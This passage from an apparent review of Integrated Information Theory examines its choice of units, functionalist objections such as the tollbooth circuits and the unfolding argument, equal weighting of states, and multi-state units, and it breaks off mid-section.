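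Marshall and colleagues prevent this growth in the number of states by allowing every unit exactly two, partly because a unit with unlimited states could hide an unlimited amount of causal power. But an analyst can describe sixteen bands with four two-state units, and 1,024 bands with ten, so finer bands add units instead of states. More units don't always mean a higher φs. The four units in this example each copy only themselves, so φs is zero, and Albantakis and colleagues report that lengthening a ring of copying units leaves its φs unchanged. However, the only general ceiling they give is one ibit for each possible connection that a cut severs, and that ceiling rises without limit as units are added. Barrett and Mediano noted in 2019 that someone would have to prove that φ-type measures stay below some fixed value over all finite divisions, and in 2026 Barrett and colleagues still considered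 this uncertain.

Such a proof may be possible. Barrett and Mediano mention Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, a measure of how fast a system generates new information, which mathematicians define by comparing all possible divisions. That measure only requires the values to have a least upper bound, but IIT requires a division that attains the maximum, because that division determines which units exist.

Continuous time has no shortest step to start from, and at very short steps nearly every unit seems only to copy itself. The capacitor's 0.59, for example, becomes 0.93 at 1 millisecond and 0.99 at a tenth of a millisecond. The table therefore shows less influence between units as the step shrinks. In many noisy systems, it also shows less at long steps, when the starting state no longer matters. The highest φs may then lie at a definite time step in between, as IIT's proponents would hope.

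If the universe does have a finite number of smallest two-state units, φs has a fixed upper limit, because larger units may not share parts and so can never outnumber the smallest ones. The list of candidates is still infinite, because Marshall and colleagues let a large unit's time step be any whole number of the smallest steps. By their formula, there are 14 ways to define the states of a large unit made of two small ones over one step, 65,534 over two steps and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ over three. They don't prove that some candidate always reaches the maximum. In their four-unit example, they stopped searching after finding a grouping with a higher φs than the ungrouped units, and noted that other groupings might have an even higher one.

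The choice of formula can also change which units have the highest φs. *Intrinsic units* includes a pair of noisy AND-like units that has a higher φs as one large unit than as two small ones. With the revised φs of *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), the result for such a pair depends on how noisy the units are. Albantakis and colleagues themselves ended their 2022 preprint with a list of ways IIT might prove wrong, including that a finite set of discrete units might be incompatible with current physics.

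## The case that only the pattern of state changes matters

Functionalists can grant that a system has discrete units and a finite table of transition probabilities, but they object that IIT's table contains distinctions that couldn't matter to experience. Suppose two circuits start in matching states, move to matching states whenever they receive the same input, and always give the same output. If one reports a pain, so does the other, after a matching series of internal steps. The match covers every possible input, including those that never occur. The circuits differ only in how each divides its overall state among its units, and functionalists see no reason why experience should depend on that.

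Engineers choose between such divisions for convenience. For example, a counter with two units, A and B, can count in ordinary binary or in Gray code, in which only one digit changes at each step:

| Count | Binary (A, B) | Gray code (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

After 3, both counters return to 0. The Gray-code counter is the earlier loop of a COPY gate and a NOT gate. Each gate affects the other, so φs is above zero. In the binary counter, A inverts its own state, and B is an XOR gate that takes A and B as inputs. B does not affect A, so φs is zero. According to IIT, the Gray-code counter is a single system with a minimal experience of its own, and the binary counter is not. A functionalist finds it hard to believe that the choice of code could make this difference.

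### One diagram, many wirings

A state-transition diagram has one point for each state of the whole system and an arrow from each state to the next. Both counters have the same diagram, a loop through 0, 1, 2 and 3. The labels are arbitrary names for whole states and don't show which units are ON.

Six different tables for two units produce this loop, because the three states after 0, 0 can come in any of six orders. The units influence each other in two of these tables, and influence runs only one way in the other four. For three units and a loop of eight states, there are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040, different tables. *Causal Composition* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2019) examined all of them with a simplified measure of integration. All these systems are perfectly predictable, but some scored zero and others scored well above zero.

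They argue that the diagram leaves out what the parts of a system do to each other. An outside observer who knows the next state of the whole system also knows the next state of each unit. But they count this information as present within the system only if some group of its units has that effect. In one of their three-unit systems, each pair of units correctly fixes the next state of a different unit, while in another with the same diagram, the pairs do this for only two of the three units.

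This explains what IIT measures, but a functionalist can still ask why experience should depend on it. In a well-known argument for functionalism, which Kanai and Ma cite, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines gradually replacing parts of a person's brain with substitutes that respond in the same way. He argues that the person's experience could hardly fade or change without the person being able to notice. However, this replacement preserves the brain's units and connections as well as its diagram, so IIT could accept the conclusion for a close enough copy. The argument doesn't show that experience would survive a change of code, in which the units take on different roles.

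Changing the code can also change behaviour. Albantakis and Tononi describe a three-unit "agent" connected to a single-unit environment. When they replace the agent with another that has the same diagram, the combined system behaves differently, because the environment still takes input from individual units, whose roles have changed. They can restore the original behaviour only by changing the environment's mechanism too. A functionalist would reply that they didn't mean cases where the outputs differ. But the example shows that matching diagrams aren't enough to preserve behaviour without matching connections to the outside.

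### Three coin counters

Albantakis and colleagues give an example in which the outputs do match. Three circuits, each made of units A, B and C, count coins at a tollbooth. An input of 1 means a valid coin has arrived and moves the circuit to its next state, while an input of 0 leaves the state unchanged. The output turns ON at the eighth coin, and the count starts again.

All three circuits have the same eight-state loop and begin with 000, 100 and 010, but they assign the later counts to different combinations of ON and OFF. Analysed in state 100, they give these results:

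| Counter | Wiring | φs (ibits) | Complexes | Φ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Feedback connects all three units | 2 | One, with three units | 21.01 |
| Second | Feedback connects all three units in a different pattern | 2 | One, with three units | 3.64 |
| Third | A acts on B and C, with no influence back to A | 0 | Three small ones | Low in each |

The first two counters are equally hard to divide into parts but differ in Φ. In the first, six of the seven possible groups of units have causes and effects of their own, with many overlaps. The second has fewer such groups and fewer overlaps. According to IIT, the first counter therefore has almost six times as much consciousness as the second, although both count the same coins by going through the same sequence of states.

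These values must be for a moment when a coin is arriving. While the input is 0, each unit keeps its own state whatever the other two are doing, like a gate that copies only itself. If the analyst holds the input at 0, φs is zero for all three counters. The counters therefore differ in φs only when a coin is arriving, which makes it harder to see this as a lasting difference in what the circuits are.

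### Two tollbooth circuits

Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, had already used a tollbooth to argue against IIT. Theirs lifts its barrier after eight quarters. They designed two circuits for it, each with three flip-flops, which are memory elements that hold a 0 or a 1 and update together on a clock signal. The circuits differ only in the code for the count and the wiring that this code requires:

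| Count | Circuit with feedback | Feed-forward circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

Hanson and Walker assigned the first circuit's states to counts at random, except that count 0 is 000, because the barrier responds to 000. The next state of every flip-flop depends on all three. For example, the first flip-flop switches state if the third is OFF, but takes the opposite of the second's state if the third is ON. Using PyPhi, they found that Φ was above zero in all eight states.

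The second circuit is an ordinary binary counter. Its first flip-flop changes with every coin, the second changes only if the first is ON, and the third changes only if the first two are both ON. This works without feedback because the count alternates between even and odd, so a single flip-flop can track which it is. The first two flip-flops can likewise track the count's remainder after division by four without input from the third. No flip-flop influences an earlier one, and Φ is zero in every state.

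Removing feedback from a circuit usually takes many more parts, so a defender of IIT can point to a difference in size or efficiency. But here each circuit has three flip-flops and eight states, and the states match one to one.

Hanson and Walker then ask how anyone could test IIT's claim that only the first circuit is conscious. Nobody can observe another system's experience directly, so a test must compare the theory's prediction with an inference from something observable. If we infer experience from inputs and outputs, as scientists do when they rely on what people report or whether they are asleep, we must draw the same conclusion about both circuits. IIT predicts a difference, so it is wrong about at least one of them and is falsified.

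The alternative is to infer experience from the states of the individual flip-flops. The only difference at that level is which code stands for which count, and apart from the difference in Φ, we have no reason to think that one code goes with experience and the other doesn't. The test would then compare the theory's prediction with itself, so it could never falsify the theory. Hanson and Walker accuse IIT's proponents of switching between these positions, using reports and sleep to support the theory in the laboratory but rejecting behaviour as a guide when the subject is a feed-forward copy.

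They add that IIT already ignores some physical differences, such as a change of gates that leaves the flip-flops' table the same. They propose that a theory of consciousness should also ignore any difference that doesn't affect the evidence for experience. Their example is group complexity, a measure that converts every circuit to a feed-forward form before assessing it. It therefore gives both tollbooths the same score. They admit that this measure seems much too simple to capture conscious experience.

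The claim that IIT is already false is the weaker half of the dilemma. It assumes that inputs and outputs are a reliable guide to experience in any system, but scientists have only had reason to trust them in people and similar animals. A functionalist may believe they are reliable in every system, but that is what the two sides disagree about.

The circuits also respond differently to intervention, so they differ in more than their labels. If someone forces the third flip-flop ON at count 0, the feed-forward circuit's first two flip-flops go to 1, 0 at the next coin, as they would have anyway. In the feedback circuit, they go to 1, 0 when they would otherwise have gone to 1, 1. Anyone with access to the hardware can confirm this. No such experiment can show whether the difference matters to experience, and on that point the charge of unfalsifiability is much harder to answer.

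### The unfolding argument

The tollbooths are a small case of the "unfolding argument", which the neuroscientist Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. A network with feedback can be unfolded into a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by using a new set of units for each time step. A two-unit network running for 100 steps would become 202 units, counting the starting pair. The evidence about whether a subject is conscious consists of reports and other behaviour, so the unfolded network would provide the same evidence as the original. According to IIT, however, the original is conscious and the unfolded version is not. Doerig and colleagues conclude that any theory tying consciousness to a particular causal structure is either false or outside science. In 2020, Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised the argument to any substitution that changes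 a theory's prediction without changing the evidence.

### IIT's reply

IIT's proponents accept that unfolding is possible in principle. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) cite the theorem that any computation can run without feedback, and they take it as a reason to stop treating behaviour as the mark of consciousness. They compare a person looking at a single dot on a blank screen with a camera system that can find the dot and stay fixed on it just as the person does. The person also experiences an extended space full of distinguishable places. They argue that we have no grounds for attributing this experience to the camera system unless something in its internal structure could account for it.

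Albantakis and colleagues distinguish what a system does from what it is, meaning its causal structure. They point out that a system that stays in one state does nothing, yet its units may still have many causes and effects that interventions would reveal. A diagram of that state would show a single arrow leading back to itself, but by their theory the system could have a rich experience.

Albantakis replies that we can validate a theory of consciousness only through our own experience. A healthy adult's report is evidence because they know what they are experiencing and can check the report against it. In the unfolding argument, reports are only outputs, without this check, which the unfolded copy would not have. She expects the dispute to depend on how well each theory explains human experience, however sophisticated machines become. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating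 Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, also describe testing the theory on people first, then extending it to machines with only as much confidence as those tests justify.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the tollbooths have already refuted IIT, but a less convincing one to the charge that nobody could ever test the theory's claim about them. If someone's brain were unfolded overnight, their report in the morning would be the same whether or not their experience had survived. Experiments on people can strengthen or weaken the case for IIT as an explanation of human consciousness, but its claim about functional copies would remain an extrapolation. Functionalists are in a similar position, since no report from the copy could confirm that it was conscious either.

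### Intrinsic computational functionalism

In June 2026, Kanai and Ma proposed a form of functionalism that incorporates much of IIT's argument. In their earlier work, two internal states counted as the same if they would produce the same outputs for every possible series of future inputs. They now think this criterion is incomplete, because it makes a system with feedback equivalent to its unfolded copy, and even to a lookup table that lists the output for every history of inputs.

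Their new criterion compares what happens inside systems when someone intervenes on their internal parts. They illustrate it with two variables, x and y. At each step, x takes the value of y, while y takes the XOR of x and an input. The output is x. A machine with two registers can carry this out, and clamping its y register at 1 is a single intervention that affects all later states of both registers. The unfolded copy has a separate part for y at each step, so imitating the clamp takes a coordinated intervention on many parts. The lookup table may have no part corresponding to y. All three give the same outputs, but only the register machine has the original organisation.

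Kanai and Ma conclude that the unfolding argument defeats theories based on inputs and outputs but not their own. They assume that consciousness depends on this kind of internal organisation, but they don't claim that it requires feedback. Their mathematics covers only deterministic systems with discrete steps and finitely many states.

| | IIT's unit-level table | Intrinsic computational functionalism |
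|---|---|---|
| Interventions on internal parts | Required | Required |
| Readings of internal parts | Every unit | Internal variables, alone or together |
| What can be a unit | A physical part, or a larger unit built from such parts | Any distinction that makes a causal difference in the system, including a mixture of hardware variables |
| Grain | Only the one with the highest φs | Possibly several at once |
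| Result | A border and an amount of consciousness | Whether two systems share the relevant organisation |

The proposal therefore drops two restrictions that matter for computers. According to Kanai and Ma, treating hardware elements as the units is a choice made from outside the system, and a combination of elements may better reflect the system's own organisation. They also leave open whether a system can be conscious at several grains at once. If it can, a computer simulation might be conscious at the level of the simulated parts, regardless of the result for the chip. IIT's proponents reject this based on an analysis of a small simulated computer, which a later section examines.

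Because elements can be combined into units, whether the two tollbooths differ in organisation depends on which units are chosen. If only single flip-flops count as units, the circuits respond differently to interventions and so have different organisations, as in IIT. But in the feedback circuit, a combined unit that is ON in states 110, 101, 011 and 100 would change with every coin, exactly like the first flip-flop of the binary counter. Two more combinations can match the other two flip-flops. With these three as its units, the feedback circuit is a binary counter, so the two tollbooths have the same organisation. Kanai and Ma require units to be the system's own and not an observer's invention, but they leave open which set of units that is. Until they settle it, their theory could be consistent with either IIT or the simpler functionalism on whether the choice of code matters.

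## Why every possible state is given equal weight

A complete transition table gives the outcome of every starting state, but not how much weight each state should get when IIT averages over them. IIT weights them all equally, even if the system spends half its time in one state and never enters another. Some critics instead weight each state by how often it occurs, which can produce quite different scores from the same table.

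### Where the equal weights enter

In the effect score, p × log₂(p/q), q is the next state's average probability over all starting states, each weighted equally. Albantakis and colleagues call q the "unconstrained" probability. For a system with N states, they add up the N entries in the next state's column and divide by N.

In the OR/AND/XOR network from earlier, state 100 always leads to 001, and no other state does. So the transition probability p is 1, q is 1/8, and the effect score is log₂ 8, or 3 ibits.

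The cause calculation uses equal weights twice. The table runs forward in time, so the analyst uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each earlier state is, given the present one. Bayes' rule needs a prior, the probability of each earlier state before considering the present one, and IIT sets every prior to 1/N. Two states, 001 and 110, lead to 100, so each has a probability of ½ of being the earlier state. The cause score is this ½ multiplied by log₂(1/q), where q is now the probability of reaching 100 averaged equally over all eight states, or 2/8. Each of the two states scores ½ × 2, or 1 ibit, so they tie as the cause of 100.

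This tie seems odd given how the network runs. State 100 leads to 001, which leads back to 100, so the network alternates between them forever. State 110 never occurs, yet under IIT it counts as just as good a cause as the state that actually came before.

### Two circuits with the same record

A recording that starts at 100 fills only two of the table's eight rows. The other six have three entries each, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to fill them with zeros and ones. One of these describes a much simpler circuit, in which A and C copy each other and B always turns OFF.

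| Now | OR/AND/XOR network next | Copying circuit next |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 100 | 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 101 | 000 |
| 110 | 100 | 001 |
| 001 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 111 | 101 |
| 011 | 101 | 100 |
| 111 | 110 | 101 |

The circuits differ in five rows, so an experimenter can tell them apart by setting each to all eight states. In IIT, φs for the three units together is above zero in the first circuit and zero in the second, where nothing affects B.

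Even when all eight rows are known, weights taken from the recording give both circuits the same score. If 100 and 001 have a weight of ½ each and the other states have none, the average probability of 001 is ½ in both circuits, and both have an effect score of 1 ibit. *On a Model for Integrated Information* (2010) similarly shows that, in an earlier version of the theory, any system that cycles through k equally likely states generates log₂ k bits, however its parts produce the cycle.

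Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, gave a larger example. Four connected elements count from 0 to 15 in binary and start again. Four unconnected elements produce the same sequence, each by replaying its own list of outputs. By the 2008 formula, integrated information is 4 or 0.19 bits in the first system, depending on its state, and always zero in the second. No recording distinguishes them, but intervention does. (The replaying elements need a memory of up to eight steps, so this system doesn't fit an ordinary transition table.)

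### From noise sources to a uniform prior

IIT has relied on imposed states from the start. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) divided a system into two parts, replaced the first with independent sources of random noise, and measured how varied the second part's responses were. The noise covers every output the first part could produce, including those that would never occur if the system ran on its own. It also blocks any influence of the second part on the first, so a correlation between them must come from the first part's effect on the second.

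This early measure described a system's general capacity, but in 2008 Balduzzi and Tononi asked what a system's present state implies about the state before it. They began with equal probabilities for all earlier states because "No perturbation can be ruled out a priori". In their network of three AND gates, only one of the eight states leads to 001, so entering 001 rules out the other seven and generates 3 bits of information. Four states lead to 000, so entering 000 generates only 1 bit. The 2014 version of the theory, in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, also required putting the candidate system into all its possible states. The 2023 version uses equal weights for both causes and effects.

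Albantakis and colleagues justify equal weighting by what they call the intrinsic perspective. If a system exists for itself, how much it exists can't depend on who observes it, so it can't depend on an observer's record either. That record varies with when it began, how long it lasted and what inputs arrived. For example, if someone starts the OR/AND/XOR network at 000, it stays there. With weights from that recording, p and q for 000 are both 1, so the effect score is zero and the network seems to have no causal power over itself. If someone starts it at 100, weights from the recording give an effect score of 1 ibit, although the gates are the same. With equal weights, the effect score is 3 ibits in either state.

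Comolatti and Hoel (2025) argue in *Consilience in Causation* that any causal measure weighting states by how often they are observed detects no causation in a system that has settled into a single state, such as a loop of COPY gates that all hold the same value.

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, go further and state that equal weights are required to capture a system's full causal power. But the argument from the intrinsic perspective only rules out weights that depend on a record. Comolatti and Hoel describe a third option, which they call a local distribution. It gives equal weight to the present state and its near neighbours, such as the states that differ from it in one unit, and none to the rest. For state 100, these neighbours are 000, 110 and 101. Local weights depend on the hardware and its present state, not on its history, and they also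 separate the two circuits:

| Weights | Effect score of 100, OR/AND/XOR (ibits) | Effect score of 100, copying circuit (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal over all eight states | 3 | 2 |
| Equal over 100 and its three neighbours | 2 | 1 |
| Observed | 1 | 1 |

A defender of IIT could reply that equal weights are the only ones that stay the same however we rename the states, while local weights require a measure of how near states are to each other and a cutoff for which ones count as near. This is a good argument when the list of states is fixed, as it is for logic gates.

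### Measures based on what a system does

Researchers who work with brain recordings usually can't impose states, and *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* points out that some states may not occur in any reasonable period of observation. In *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, Barrett and Seth (2011) therefore based their measure on the observed frequencies of states. They calculate how much a system's present state reveals about its state some time earlier, then subtract what each of two parts reveals about its own past. They choose the division that leaves the smallest remainder after adjusting for the size of the parts.

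Unlike the 2008 measure, this measure works for continuous voltages and for systems with memory. But Barrett and Seth note that it isn't defined for deterministic systems, because it doesn't use an intervention to introduce probabilities. It could be applied to the alternating gates only if the analyst treated their starting state as unknown.

Barrett and Seth describe the 2008 measure as partly measuring capacity (what a system could do) and their own as measuring process (what it has done). *Measuring Integrated Information* draws the same contrast, between mechanism and dynamics. An anaesthetist needs a measure of process to tell whether a patient's brain activity has become less integrated, while an engineer needs to intervene on two chips with the same activity to tell whether they have the same wiring.

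The two kinds of measure can agree closely. Barrett and Seth compared theirs with a version of the 2008 measure adapted to continuous variables, using nine simulated networks of eight noisy units each. The results were identical for two networks and within about 12% of each other for six. For the ninth, one result was twice the other because the two measures divided the network in different places. However, the adapted version based its range of possible states on how much each unit normally varied, so it still depended on observation.

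The two approaches are hard to test against each other as accounts of consciousness. Suppose a researcher disables some neurons that are silent anyway. This changes the transition table, so IIT's result can change, while a measure based on the recording stays the same. But the other neurons behave exactly as before, so the person's reports don't change. The evidence would therefore have to be indirect, such as which measure better explains differences in experience when brain activity and wiring both vary.

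### States that never occur

For large systems, equal weighting can make the average depend almost entirely on states that never occur. Suppose 100 neurons fire independently, each in 5% of time steps. In about 99% of steps, ten or fewer of them fire, but only about one in 65 quadrillion of their 2¹⁰⁰ possible states has ten or fewer neurons firing. In 98% of the possible states, 40 or more neurons fire, and the system would be very unlikely to enter any of these states in the age of the universe.

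Comolatti and Hoel show the problem with equal weights by describing a houseplant that dies because a friend forgot to water it. The plant would also have survived if the Queen of England had watered it, so if all possibilities count equally, she is as much to blame as the friend. They think equal weights make sense when a model already leaves out such remote possibilities, and they give connected logic gates as an example.

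IIT's proponents can answer that the weights were never meant to represent how often states occur. In their view, what a gate would do in states it never enters is part of what the gate is. This is a good reason to include every row of the table, but it doesn't explain why a remote state should count as much as a near one. Calculating φs for realistic networks with both equal and local weights would show how much the choice of weights matters. It would matter little if the same units formed complexes either way. Comolatti and Hoel found that a dozen other measures of causation behaved similarly with equal, local and observed weights in a simple 16-state model, but they did not test φs.

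States that the physical system can't be put into pose a different problem, because they have no interventional probabilities. For example, when two switches stood for the protein p53, some combinations of the switches matched no level of the protein. In IIT, parts that can't be set separately aren't separate units, so the modeller should redraw the units.

It is less clear whether a state should get equal weight if an experimenter can impose it only by damaging the hardware, for example with a voltage that burns out a transistor. The measured transition probabilities would then describe a broken circuit. To settle such cases, IIT would need a rule for which interventions leave a mechanism intact.

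### Equal on which scale?

For a continuous quantity, equal weights on one scale are unequal on another. The leaking capacitor from earlier is still ON after 5 milliseconds if it started above about 0.71 volts. How probable that is depends on what the experimenter spreads evenly across the ON range of 0.5 to 1 volt:

| Quantity with equal weights | Probability of still being ON after 5 ms |
|---|---|
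| Voltage | 0.59 |
| Stored energy (proportional to voltage squared) | 0.67 |
| Logarithm of voltage, as in decibels | 0.50 |

Engineers use all three scales, and nothing about the capacitor makes one of them the right choice. Limits on the voltage don't determine which scale to use, although they avoid the separate problem of spreading probability over an infinite range.

Equal weighting is also ambiguous when a system's future depends on several past states. Barrett and Seth list three ways to impose it: treat the past states as independent and give every possible value of each equal weight, set all but the latest to zero, or give equal weight to the possible values of just one and derive the others from a model. They see no obvious way to choose.

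They also point out that integrated information depends on the coordinates used to describe a system. For example, two voltages could instead be described by their sum and difference, which gives the analyst different parts to separate. They wonder whether the coordinates with the highest integrated information might count as the natural ones. IIT uses a similar rule to set its grain.

If nature has smallest units with a finite number of states, the analyst can count the states at that level, and the problem of scale disappears there. Otherwise IIT would need a reason to prefer one scale, or a proof that its results don't depend on the scale. Comolatti and Hoel mention causal geometry, which extends a related measure to continuous systems, but they classify it as using local weights.

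### Equal over small units or over groups

Equal weights on the states of small units don't stay equal when a modeller groups the units. Four two-state units have 16 states. If a model keeps only the number of units that are ON, one state gives a total of zero, four give one, six give two, four give three and one gives four. Equal weights on the 16 states therefore make a total of two six times as likely as a total of zero, whereas equal weights on the five totals would give each a weight of 1/5. *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory* uses the unequal weights when it describes a network by the sum of its units' states.

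*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) assigns equal weights again to the states at the larger scale. It uses effective information, the average number of bits the next state provides about the state the experimenter imposed. In one type of example, seven states lead at random to one another and an eighth leads only to itself. With equal weights on the eight states, effective information is 0.54 bits. Grouping the seven into one leaves two states, each of which leads only to itself. With equal weights on those two, effective information rises to 1 bit. The paper calls such an increase causal emergence.

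But if we keep the original weights, the two large states have weights of 7/8 and 1/8, and effective information is still 0.54 bits, so the whole increase comes from resetting the weights to ½ each. The paper's defence is that weights should be equal over the states that a model explicitly contains, and that imposing a large state means averaging over the small states within it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the related objection that the increase disappears when states are weighted by how often they are observed. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) accepts this for the average over all transitions, but reports that some individual transitions still show an increase.

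IIT 4.0 also resets the weights to be equal when it moves to larger units (a later section explains how it builds them). Its proponents can defend this by saying that the grain with the highest φs is the real one, so the states at that grain are the real alternatives. However, the weights affect which grain has the highest φs, so this defence partly assumes what it is meant to show. Recalculating φs for the published examples with weights carried up from the smallest units would show how much of the larger units' advantage comes from resetting the weights.

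## Units that depend on each other within a step, and units with more than two states

IIT can use a table of transition probabilities only if each row obeys the product rule (conditional independence), meaning that the probability of a joint next state is the product of the units' separate probabilities. PyPhi's *Conditional Independence* notes that any deterministic table obeys this rule, so tables for error-free logic gates always do. A table for noisy units can break it even when every row is filled in correctly.

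### Two units that share a coin toss

Suppose units A and B both display the result of the same fair coin toss at every step, whatever they displayed before. Every row of their table is then the same:

| | 00 next | 10 next | 01 next | 11 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual probability | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Product rule | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Each unit is ON half the time, so multiplying their probabilities gives every joint state a probability of 1/4. A and B always agree, but under the product rule they would disagree half the time.

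This correlation isn't part of either unit's mechanism. In IIT, a unit's mechanism is the rule that gives its probability of turning ON from each present state. For both A and B, that probability is always 1/2, so you can't tell from the two rules that the units always agree. The correlation also has no direction. In the causal networks that *What caused what?* (2017) describes, time order shows which unit acted on which, but two units that match at the same moment have no such order.

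Cutting a connection also stops making sense when units depend on each other within a step. To cut the connection from A to B, as Mayner and colleagues define it, the analyst replaces A's input to B with random noise, while every other unit that reads A still receives its true state. The analyst does this by averaging B's probabilities over A's present states and then multiplying the units' probabilities together. For this pair, the averaging changes nothing, because A's present state has no effect on B, but the multiplication lowers the probability of 00 from 1/2 to 1/4. By the usual formula, the cut would seem to remove 1/2 × log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4), or 0.5 ibits, although there was no connection to cut. The pair's intrinsic information is in fact zero, because all the rows of its transition table are the same.

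### Adding a unit, shortening the step or merging

In *Computing the Integrated Information of a Quantum Mechanism*, Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023) attribute failures of the product rule in non-quantum systems to incomplete knowledge or too long a time step. They don't count the resulting correlation as part of the system's own causal power.

If the missing knowledge is about a common cause, the modeller can add that cause as a unit. In the example, let C be the coin, tossed one step earlier, and let A and B each copy C. If C is ON now, A and B will both be ON next, while C has an even chance of either state. With C included, the product rule holds. A and B don't affect each other or C, so φs is zero for every group of these units, as it should be for two displays wired to one coin.

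Other cases have more than one possible common cause. PyPhi's documentation describes two units that keep their states if they agree and have an even chance of swapping them if they disagree. From 10, the pair goes to 10 or 01 with probability 1/2 each, but the product rule would also allow 00 and 11. The documentation repairs this with a random third unit, C, that makes the pair swap when it is ON and stay the same when it is OFF. However, a different circuit, in which C picks which of the two units will be ON, would behave the same way:

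| A, B now | Swapping circuit, C OFF | Swapping circuit, C ON | Picking circuit, C OFF | Picking circuit, C ON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 10 | 10 | 01 | 01 | 10 |
| 01 | 01 | 10 | 01 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

If C is ON half the time, both circuits produce the original table for A and B, so that table isn't enough to identify the real circuit. In the swapping circuit, A and B don't affect each other when C is OFF, while in the picking circuit they always do. The modeller has to find C in the hardware and intervene on it, because an invented C would meet the mathematical requirements without describing the system.

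Adding C can also make the verdict on A and B depend on C's state. If the candidate system is A and B in the swapping circuit and both are ON, the IIT 4.0 formulas give a φs above zero when C is ON and zero when C is OFF. (The next section explains how IIT treats units like C that are outside the candidate system.)

A shorter time step helps when one unit affects another within the original step. Suppose A updates to a random value at the start of every 10-millisecond step and holds it, and B copies A a millisecond later. Readings every 10 milliseconds show two units that always agree. Readings every millisecond show that B follows A, so the model can treat the correlation as an ordinary influence of A on B. But the finer model also needs a unit that times A's updates. Without one, A's next state would depend on how long ago A last updated, which the table doesn't record.

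The remaining option is to merge A and B into one unit with four states. The product rule then holds because there is only one probability to multiply. For the pair that swaps, the merged unit stays in state 11 with certainty, and the average probability of 11 over all four starting states is 1/4, so its effect score is 2 ibits. Merging also makes it impossible to cut A from B. Because an analyst could use merging to remove any failure of the product rule, IIT restricts it. The parts must be what *Intrinsic cause-effect power* calls "maximally irreducible within", which requires them to be an integrated system already. The two coin displays fail this test, since their φs is zero once the coin is in the model. The test also requires a table for the separate parts that obeys the product rule, so parts without such a table can't be merged.

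### Units with more than two states

Many parts of real systems have more than two relevant states. A neuron, for example, might be silent, firing slowly or firing in bursts. IIT's formulas allow any finite number of states, but PyPhi originally handled only two, so Gomez and colleagues extended it to handle more.

The number of joint states is the product of each unit's number of states, so one three-state unit and two two-state units have 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 joint states. In the short form of the table, a two-state unit needs one probability per row, but a three-state unit needs two, since the three sum to 1. Gomez and colleagues used the long form instead because it works for any mixture of units. To cut a connection from a three-state unit, the analyst averages over its three states with a weight of 1/3 each, and the product rule still applies.

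The user must also enter the number of states of each unit, because a table with 16 rows and 16 columns could describe either four two-state units or two four-state units. Gomez and colleagues generated 1,000 such tables at random and analysed each one both ways, using formulas from between IIT 3.0 and 4.0. On average, 13.8 of the 15 possible groups of units had causes and effects of their own when the table was treated as four units, compared with 2.9 of the 3 possible groups when it was treated as two. The two Φ values for the same table were correlated but usually different, just as Φ differed between the coin counters that shared a state-transition diagram.

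For random tables with the same number of units, average Φ was higher when each unit had more states. Every state in a random table tends to have its own effects, but adding states that make no difference can lower Φ. Gomez and colleagues simulated three neurons, each of which fires if it has not just fired and at least one of the others has. One firing in five produces two impulses instead of one, with the same effect on the other neurons. Integrated information was lower when the model distinguished zero, one and two impulses than when it recorded only whether each neuron fired.

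The formula for intrinsic information explains why. Suppose one of these neurons is certain to fire next, and its average probability of firing over all starting states is 0.5. With two states, the score is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.5), or 1 ibit. With three states, the most likely outcome is a single impulse, which has a probability of 0.8 and an average probability of 0.4 over all starting states, so the score is 0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.4), or 0.8 ibits. Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanism Integrated Information*, deliberately chose a measure that behaves this way. If a modeller splits each state into *n* equally likely versions that nothing in the system controls, the score falls to 1/*n* of its previous value, which is why finer bands lowered the noisy voltage's score earlier.

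### A protein network and its binary versions

Gomez and colleagues then analysed the model of the tumour-suppressing protein p53 mentioned earlier. The other two units are the amounts of a second protein, Mdm2, inside the cell's nucleus and in the cytoplasm around it. The rules are short:

- p53 goes to level 2 if nuclear Mdm2 is OFF and to level 0 if it is ON.
- Cytoplasmic Mdm2 turns ON only if p53 is at level 2.
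- Nuclear Mdm2 turns ON if p53 is at level 0 or cytoplasmic Mdm2 is ON.

p53 needs three levels because it acts on the two kinds of Mdm2 at different thresholds. Level 1 is high enough to stop turning nuclear Mdm2 ON but too low to turn cytoplasmic Mdm2 ON. The network never enters level 1 by itself, so only an intervention can reveal this difference.

Two newer methods fill in the four rows that the standard conversion to two-state units leaves blank. Fauré and Kaji's method replaces p53 with two interchangeable switches, and the number of switches that are ON gives p53's level. Tonello's method is designed to preserve feedback loops when levels change one step at a time, and it makes the switches depend on each other.

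The researchers compared all three versions in the state where only nuclear Mdm2 is ON, which the network never leaves. In the original model and in Fauré and Kaji's version, only single units had causes and effects of their own. In Tonello's version, many groups of units did too, and Φ was higher. Neither binary version had the same Φ as the original.

They also converted 100 random networks of each of three types and measured how well the binary Φ correlated with the original:

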